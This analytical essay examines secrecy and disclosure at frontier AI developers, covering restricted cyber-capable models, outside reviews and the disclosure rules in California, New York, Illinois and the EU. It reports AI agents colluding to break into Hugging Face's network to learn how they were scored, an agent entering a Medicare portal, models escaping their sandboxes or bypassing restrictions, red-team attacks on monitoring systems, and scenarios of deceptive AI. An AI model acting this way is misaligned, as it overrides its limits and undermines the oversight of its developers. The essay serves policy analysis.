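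Faster patching also carries risks. In November 2026, outages hit American airlines, banks and an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. The NSA outage came after major flaws were patched in PHP, a programming language for websites. AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a weekly news digest, also cites a report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws had temporarily overwhelmed systems. That report relies on three unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about the cause of the other outages. Still, an organisation that has to rush out hundreds of patches will have little time to test them.

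### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI imposed a similar restriction on its Astra model in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model the company's highest rating for hacking ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially limit its advanced security functions to a small group of testers. More defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, the broader tier of its programme for vetted security users.

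OpenAI did not name the testers, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Keeping the names private may make the testers less obvious targets for someone who wants to steal access, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which industries OpenAI has left out. Outsiders could partly judge this for Anthropic from its list of launch partners. Forlini also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as an important source of revenue, so the company has both a commercial and a security interest in who gets access.

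During testing, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the maintainers. The results of OpenAI's wider Daybreak programme are clearer. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes four flaws that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found with OpenAI's models in software used by EU institutions. All four now have fixes. Poland's computer emergency team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, but a fix that stops a real attack is better evidence of protection than a long list of possible flaws.

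Google has taken the same approach with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for trusted defenders, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026).

### The defenders left out

When AI companies limit a model's release, they decide which defenders get protection first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, while security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure scrambled for access to the leading models. A security vendor with early access can find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot, so a restriction aimed at attackers may also hold back defenders without access.

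Anthropic widened the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for choosing the first 200, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the programme had reached about one in a thousand.

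The clearest account from a defender without access comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into its network. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models run by other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that those models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight Chinese models that AISI had tested, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

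Another advantage of GLM-5.2 was that Hugging Face could run it on its own computers, so no stolen passwords left the company. An attacker could have used the same open-weight model. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, criticised the lack of any verified way for people responding to an attack to get past AI safeguards. Her criticism was somewhat too sweeping, since OpenAI already vetted security users and Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that lifted some restrictions for professionals. Still, a programme that requires an application is little help to someone who discovers an intruder before applying.

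OpenAI reorganised Daybreak in August. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thought that the Blue tier, which covers responding to attacks, fixed the problem that Hugging Face had run into. The available figures are not enough to tell whether he was right. In tests of advanced security requests, the special model for the most trusted users answered 95%, the Blue version of the general model 2% and the ordinary version 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Those requests included some to develop attacks, so the Blue version might refuse them but still analyse a log. Astra may also differ, since some of the hacking results OpenAI published for it were obtained with Blue access.

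### When withholding helps defenders

Restricting a capability helps defenders when a few organisations can use it to fix weaknesses for everyone else and attackers do not yet have anything comparable. For example, if the capability finds a flaw in a major operating system, only the maker needs the details, because users can protect themselves by installing its update. If everyone learned the details at once, attackers could exploit the flaw before slower users had installed the update.

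The same restriction harms defenders who have to protect themselves. A bank that writes its own software cannot wait for Microsoft to find the flaws in it, and a company under attack needs help that day. Concealing that a danger exists is harder to justify, because even without a patch, people who know about a weakness can disconnect the affected machine, watch it more closely or buy a different product. Keeping quiet makes sense mainly if the warning would reveal the flaw to attackers and the people at risk could do nothing with it.

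The choice is harder when maintainers are overloaded, because sending them more reports does not produce more patches. People who check the reports and help write the patches may be more useful to them. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of free Claude use for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), and since October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to its newer models. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. If it was right, organisations still waiting for access in December 2026 could soon face attackers who can use similarly capable models without approval.

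## What secrecy does to outside checks on AI developers

Engineers who expect outsiders to read their safety tests have a reason to run them properly, and the outsiders may notice mistakes the engineers missed. If a developer grows careless when nobody can check its work, secrecy meant to prevent misuse will make accidents more likely.

The earlier model counted public oversight among the other benefits that secrecy loses (B). If oversight prevents accidents, part of its value belongs with the probabilities instead. Let c be the rise in the probability of a serious accident when outsiders cannot check the developer, and suppose that an accident would do as much harm as misuse. Secrecy then pays only if

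(s·a − d − c)·H > B

In the earlier example, secrecy that prevented nine tenths of the attackers' gain avoided 13 units of harm and lost 5 units of other benefits. If c is 0.8%, the harm avoided falls to 5 units and secrecy only breaks even. Nobody has measured c. For a developer that is just as careful without supervision, c would be close to zero, so the objection depends on whether outsiders find things that insiders miss.

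### What outside reviewers have found

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of AI models. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic considered the danger that AI systems would greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR considered the survey very weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

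Outsiders have also run test attacks on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems in March, and in October one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. One or two people found them in three weeks, which suggests that the companies' own checks had missed a good deal.

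These reviewers worked with confidential access, so none of them needed the company to publish its secrets. A supporter of secrecy can therefore value outside checks and still deny that the public has to carry them out. But the public then has to trust the reviewer, who may be unable to show the evidence. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, so readers got no second opinion on whether all of that material needed to stay private.

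Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, in code that anyone could read.

### Kantrowitz on secret projects

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay published with the Foresight Institute, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country that develops technology in secret may gain at first but will eventually fall behind a more open rival. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". This definition would cover information about an AI developer's accidents and test results much more clearly than its model weights.

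He also argues that an engineer in a secret project who thinks the design is wrong can't ask outside experts to support her, as she could in an open one, so the dispute is likely to go to whoever has more influence. Managers may choose the option that flatters them or avoid a change that would embarrass them. A project that makes small improvements to a known technology can survive this, but an ambitious one will probably have several false starts, and each time someone has to admit that the current approach has failed.

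Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy protects corruption. People who never have to justify their decisions to outsiders can get away with waste, delay and favours to their allies. He expected the damage to grow, because an organisation carries its habits into the next secret project and the people who should correct those habits share them. An open society that turns to secrecy in an emergency keeps its good habits for a while, which let Kantrowitz reconcile his argument with the success of the Manhattan Project.

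He gave few examples and even fewer sources. Private companies are an obvious problem for his argument, since they routinely develop products in secret and often do it well. Companies eventually have to sell their products, a test that a secret weapons programme may never face. But customers are better at noticing that a product doesn't work than that it carries a rare and serious risk.

Old secret agencies are another difficulty for the view that secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline, and it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes, years before academic researchers did. Growing budgets might have hidden a decline, and outsiders can't easily see waste in a secret agency. Still, this record fits steady harm better than growing harm. If the harm is steady,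 secrecy can be worthwhile for as long as its benefits last, whereas growing harm would eventually outweigh them.

There is firmer evidence that companies withhold or dispute evidence of risk when it threatens their business. A 2025 draft report by experts advising California on AI described how the tobacco and energy industries had tried to undermine such evidence. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes the experts' view that independent risk assessment could have led to more effective policy.

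Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made the milder allegation that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. If they are right, even a company that publishes its test results may leave the public less worried than its own staff.

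### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific argument in 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

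He expected the company to keep it secret for some months. He guessed that the public was already learning of new capabilities three to nine months after they first existed. He thought leaders would try to lengthen the delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. If AI systems did much of the research, fewer employees would need to know.

If development were secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to heed and which precautions were worth taking. Kokotajlo thought executives would tell the president about the project even if their motives were entirely selfish. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might close it, while one who had agreed to the secrecy would be more likely to see the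 whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system more capable than humans whose goals, unknown to its makers, differed from the ones they intended. Developers can find and repair some such failures. In other cases the system tries to stop them from noticing, and a single failure of that kind could be catastrophic once the system has enough access and responsibility. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They might abuse it without being villains, for example by clinging to power because they feared a trial over risks they had taken earlier.

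Like Bostrom, he had opposed openness because it would make the race closer. He had also worried that the winner might use AGI to seize power, and thought the best protection was for responsible people to build it first. By 2025 he expected the situation to be so chaotic that responsible people would be tempted to seize power too. He had also come to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway, as Soviet intelligence had found out about the Manhattan Project.

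Kokotajlo also thought he had been too simplistic about openness, which at one extreme means publishing weights and code. He now wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do and to see how the people in charge made difficult decisions, but he still wanted to keep the weights from terrorists. He proposed that a company whose AI exceeded certain test scores should publish its best internal results and its reasons for thinking the system safe, let its employees criticise those reasons in public without prior approval, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally.

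Access on that scale would also create a risk of misuse. If each of the 10,000 researchers independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of abusing the access or losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one case would be about 63%. One case would not necessarily be a disaster, because the developer could monitor use and close accounts, and the weights would stay on its computers. Kokotajlo accepted that hostile actors would learn some things sooner, but thought project leaders and officials would exaggerate this drawback. He expected the extra scrutiny to bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

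The most doubtful step in the AI Futures Project essay is the claim that announcements would hardly affect the race. Proof that a rival has succeeded could help competitors attract investors and justify larger budgets, even if they were already trying hard. But reports of what a system can do help a rival less than its methods, which Kokotajlo did not propose to publish. He also acknowledged that the same few people would still make the decisions. Outsiders could give them better advice, but would need some other source of power to make them follow it.

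### Safety and commercial reasons together

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but that this would change.

Anthropic gave the same two reasons in November 2026. It had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found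 most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

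Outsiders can't tell which reason weighed more, but they can compare what a company hides with the danger it describes.

**Does the secrecy cover only what is dangerous?** OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4 than a concern about criminals could justify. Criminals could do nothing with the number of parameters in a model they did not have, though a rival laboratory could learn from it. Anthropic's explanation is narrower and fits a concern about careless competitors, but nobody outside can tell whether the missing pages contain only the causes of the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

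A developer worried about misuse should be willing to admit failures that would not help an attacker. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's harmful behaviour alongside the technical report. In July 2026 it described an internal model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then opened a public change request on GitHub, although it had been told to post the results in Slack. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got around restrictions on data and tools. Both accounts are in Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). Anthropic also let METR publish the overall speedup, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. These disclosures count in the companies' favour, though each company chose what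 to admit and outsiders don't know what it left out.

Some AI developers have given independent reviewers access that the public does not have. OpenAI let ARC Evals, now METR, test early versions of GPT-4, and said it planned to share more technical details with third parties. For the 2026 study, Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, computing figures and about 15 staff interviews, but withheld a few items as too sensitive. In October, under a separate arrangement, it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, and METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. Details of how the models are built remain off limits.

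The companies still choose their reviewers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models. A company can also have a legitimate reason to hesitate over granting access, since every reviewer is another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

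Some secrecy is temporary, and some has no stated end. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after nine months, having looked for misuse and found little. Its GPT-4 report gave no date or condition for publishing what it had left out. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing its redactions and would soon publish its own analysis of the speedup, which would give outsiders something to check.

A company that does badly on these tests may still be right to keep a particular secret. GPT-4's training method could have been dangerous in the wrong hands even if OpenAI mainly wanted to protect its lead. But OpenAI's word would then be poor evidence of the danger, so someone without a commercial interest should assess it.

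### Hugging Face and Medicare

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret after that, but it could have said very little about the cause. It published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood also published reports.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about learning how the scoring worked, and less about stealing the answers, although news reports commonly described the agents as trying to cheat on a test. The difference matters to other developers because locking away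 the answers might not have prevented the attack. Findings like these are of little use to a criminal, and by late August Hugging Face had had six weeks to secure its network.

Investigators could partly reconstruct the attack because the agents had written their reasoning in ordinary language. Olson points out in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that OpenAI's next model, Astra, reportedly does some of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't monitor Astra as well as the previous model, though it had reportedly limited the technique to keep some reasoning readable. If developers use the technique more extensively, a company could give reviewers every file it has and still be unable to show them why an agent acted as it did.

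The notice to the Australian government was much slower. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August, but the government did not know until 10 September. That was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew, and at least ten weeks after the agent gained access.

If the weakness was still open, an immediate public announcement that mentioned the portal might have drawn other attackers to it, and technical details would have helped them more. A confidential message to the government would have carried almost none of this risk, because the government was responsible for the portal and had every reason to keep the weakness quiet until it was fixed. Officials could also have searched their records for other intruders who had used the same route.

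OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, and a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. That might justify a delay of several days, but a company can warn the government early and say that the facts are uncertain. Whatever the law required, the argument from misuse supports withholding the technical details from the public and gives almost no support to keeping the incident secret from the government.

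### Powerful models that stay inside the company

Axios raised the possibility on 24 November that companies might permanently keep their most capable models to themselves. Its sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, and that some employees wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought researchers could still find ways to control the most advanced models. Business Today also mentions a middle course, giving customers advanced abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its models.

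The sources described models far more capable than those being sold. Yeni Şafak relays Axios' account that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

If employees can't control a model, the case for not selling it is strong. But the Hugging Face attack came from models under test, so outsiders would still be in some danger even if the model weren't sold. Outsiders would also lose one of their main ways of learning what a model can do, because independent researchers usually begin testing a model when they can use it.

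METR's November study gives a rough idea of how much the public misses. Anthropic had earlier reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. When METR included newer, unreleased models, its estimate from test scores rose to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but it suggests that public data lag behind the companies' own.

A company can keep such a model from customers and still publish its test scores and failures. OpenAI did some of this on 18 November. It wrote that it now held models back if it needed more time, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as one of them. It also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as Infobae reports. Axios' sources disclosed more, but they were anonymous, and outsiders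 cannot check the models they described. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK. Members of Congress could ask them about dangers and failures without asking how to train the models.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure of its progress that laboratories usually keep as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The measure concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave each model's log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. The table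 converts some scores back into a typical probability, assuming they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | An internal model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

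Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on this score and other measurements, and not pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI might gain from a limit that held back its rivals, so its motives may be mixed here too.

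Publishing a test score creates negligible misuse risk, because a criminal can do nothing with it. A competitor learns how far ahead OpenAI is but not how it got there. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own model, which it put in the same range as the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, developers who discover that they are close together may take greater risks. But if developers agreed to stop at a common limit, knowing one another's scores would help them see whether anyone had broken the agreement.

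The score would be an incomplete basis for a limit. Training a model to reason at length can greatly increase what it can do without improving the score, and scores from companies that use different test data are hard to compare. Microsoft could compare scores directly only because it had access to OpenAI's test set, which consists of OpenAI's private code. Other outsiders cannot check the figures, so a binding limit would need an auditor who could repeat the test.

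The release also put pressure on Anthropic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected that METR's unredacted report contained equivalent scores, though he said he had no inside information. Calvin argued that OpenAI's decision showed such scores could not be very sensitive commercially. His argument weakens the case for hiding scores, but it doesn't answer McCandlish's concern about revealing the causes of the speedup. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to stay silent. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi noted that securities rules restricted what it could safely publish until 14 December.

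## Telling some people and not others

An auditor who could run OpenAI's private pretraining test could confirm the company's scores without publishing the test. Arrangements like this bear on the fifth premise of the argument for secrecy, that no milder measure would work as well. The main milder measures in AI law and policy are redaction, confidential reports to a regulator, independent audits and vetted access for researchers.

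| Measure | Who learns what | Who checks the withholding | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Everyone reads the document except for the removed passages | Often only the developer | The developer removes embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones |
| Confidential reporting | A government office reads a fuller account | The office, if it has the power and the expertise | The office misunderstands the report, ignores it or loses it to thieves |
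| Independent audit | The auditor reads the originals and others read the conclusions | The auditor | The auditor wants to keep the client, or answers too narrow a question |
| Vetted access | Selected researchers study the material itself | Whoever selects the researchers | The selector prefers friendly researchers, or a recipient leaks |

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much leakage would make such sharing worse than complete secrecy. In the example, complete secrecy prevented nine tenths of the attackers' gain and avoided 13 units of harm compared with publication. If the holder tells defenders in confidence and they get the full benefit, the harm avoided is 20 × s. Sharing is therefore better as long as s is above 13/20, or 0.65.

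Suppose that each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking the information to attackers, independently of the others. With n recipients, s falls to 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.66 for six recipients and 0.63 for seven, so the holder could tell at most six. If each had only a 1% chance of leaking, the holder could tell up to 32. This example uses invented figures and applies only if a few recipients can protect everyone else, but it shows why the recipients' security matters as much as their number.

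### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to write these measures into a law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model.

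A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that wants to keep a training method from its competitors can therefore say so, without falsely claiming that the method would help terrorists. But the public may lose safety information for a purely commercial reason.

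The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to explain applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some limit of this kind is necessary, because disclosing that a missing passage concerns an unrepaired flaw in a particular system could lead attackers to the flaw. But the limit also lets the developer decide how much explanation is safe.

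The explanations would be most useful if developers gave a separate reason for each redaction. Someone who learns that nine of ten redactions protect trade secrets can judge the document better than someone who reads that all ten protect "trade secrets and public safety". The statute does not require a particular format, so a developer might try to satisfy it with a general statement.

Nobody in the state government routinely compares the published version with the original. The attorney general can sue a large developer over a document that breaks the rules, and a court could then examine the copy kept for five years, but someone must first suspect that a redaction was unjustified. An employee might suspect this, and the law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most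 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to be subject to it.

SB 53 may not cover the most disputed redactions of 2026, which Anthropic made to METR's report on the pace of AI research. The Act's redaction rules apply to documents that a developer publishes in order to comply with it, and an outside group's voluntary study does not obviously qualify. Anthropic nevertheless described the missing material and gave its reasons for removing it, which is roughly what the Act would require. One reason, commercial sensitivity, falls under the Act's trade secrets ground. Another, the worry about helping rivals go faster, would fall under public safety only if one accepts the argument that a closer race is more dangerous.

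Nathan Calvin publicly challenged Anthropic's secrecy, but he could not force the company to restore anything. METR could not force it to either, even by objecting under its separate October arrangement.

#### Incidents and internal use

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. On the office's reporting form, developers give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

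The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that involves the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

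On the published facts, an AI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have met any of these conditions. A developer also might not have to report the theft of its weights if it discovered the theft before anyone had used the weights to hurt people. That is odd for a law about misuse, because early notice would give the government the most time to prepare.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This is one of the few legal ways for a government to learn about models that a company never sells. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

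People cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through California's public records law. The California Legislature explained that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a sound reason for withholding some of their contents, but the exemption covers every report, even one about an old incident that could no longer help anyone do harm. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. If only two or three companies report anything, the office may have to leave out much useful detail to keep them anonymous.

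### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union gives its regulator much more. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) sends a full report on each of its riskiest models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so it can't withhold anything in the report from the regulator as a trade secret. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

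The developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to send only flattering examples. If outside evaluators tested the model, the developer passes on their available reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

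The European public sees less than the AI Office does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks. They can also decline to follow the code and show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

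New York and Illinois adopted California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the requirement to keep a copy for five years. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Earlier drafts also required an outside audit, but lawmakers dropped it from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

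Illinois kept that idea in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes significantly further than the other two state laws because it requires an independent audit every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who routinely sees unredacted documents | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor | The AI Office |
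| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every 3 months | The same | The same | Mainly in reports on models that go on the market |
| Can the public request incident reports? | No, exempt | No, exempt | No, exempt | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply |
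| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but outside evaluators test many models |

The European system is weaker than the American ones in covering models that a company uses only internally. Its main report is due when a developer puts a model on the market. A company that kept its best model for its own use might never have to write one about that model, although the code calls for a high-level account of the developer's plans for the next six months. The three state laws require regular summaries of risks from internal use, whether or not the model goes on sale.

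### What the auditor sees

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

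The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains the rules on frameworks, risk summaries and redactions, so an auditor could find that a redaction was unnecessary or badly explained. None of the other three systems regularly requires an independent outsider to make that comparison, though the AI Office can do so when a developer publishes a summary.

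The finding might still never reach the public in full. The developer receives the audit report, removes what it considers appropriate under the same redaction clause, and publishes the rest with a high-level summary within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the same redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no provision explicitly entitles them, or any other state body, to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one. The attorney general might do so in a lawsuit, since the developer has to keep the original for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

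The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and examines its internal controls, but the Act largely leaves the developer to write its own safety framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. The audit's stated scope also does not include the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act. METR has conducted less formal reviews, but it assesses whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk, which is closer to what the public needs to know.

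Auditors can also become too friendly with the companies that hire them. A fixed fee removes the crudest incentive to please the client, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to do so. Illinois currently lets developers choose their auditors and sets no limit on how long they may keep them. It could weaken the incentive by choosing the auditors itself or by making companies change auditors every few years.

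### Researchers with special access

Researchers with vetted access can choose their own questions, while an auditor answers one set by law, so the researchers are more likely to discover a danger that nobody thought to include in an audit. They may also publish their conclusions, subject to the conditions they accepted. OpenAI gave research groups early access to GPT-2 on these terms.

How well this arrangement works depends heavily on who vets the researchers. A developer that chooses its own can exclude its critics and cite a security concern that nobody else can examine. It may not need to exclude them, because researchers who hope for further access have reason to soften their criticism.

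The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, handles this better. A national regulator, instead of the platform, decides which researchers qualify to study a very large platform's internal data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform then has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. If it objects, it must propose another way to give the researchers what they need, and the regulator decides. The law covers data about harms from platforms, so it does not give researchers access to AI laboratories, but lawmakers could apply the same procedure to them.

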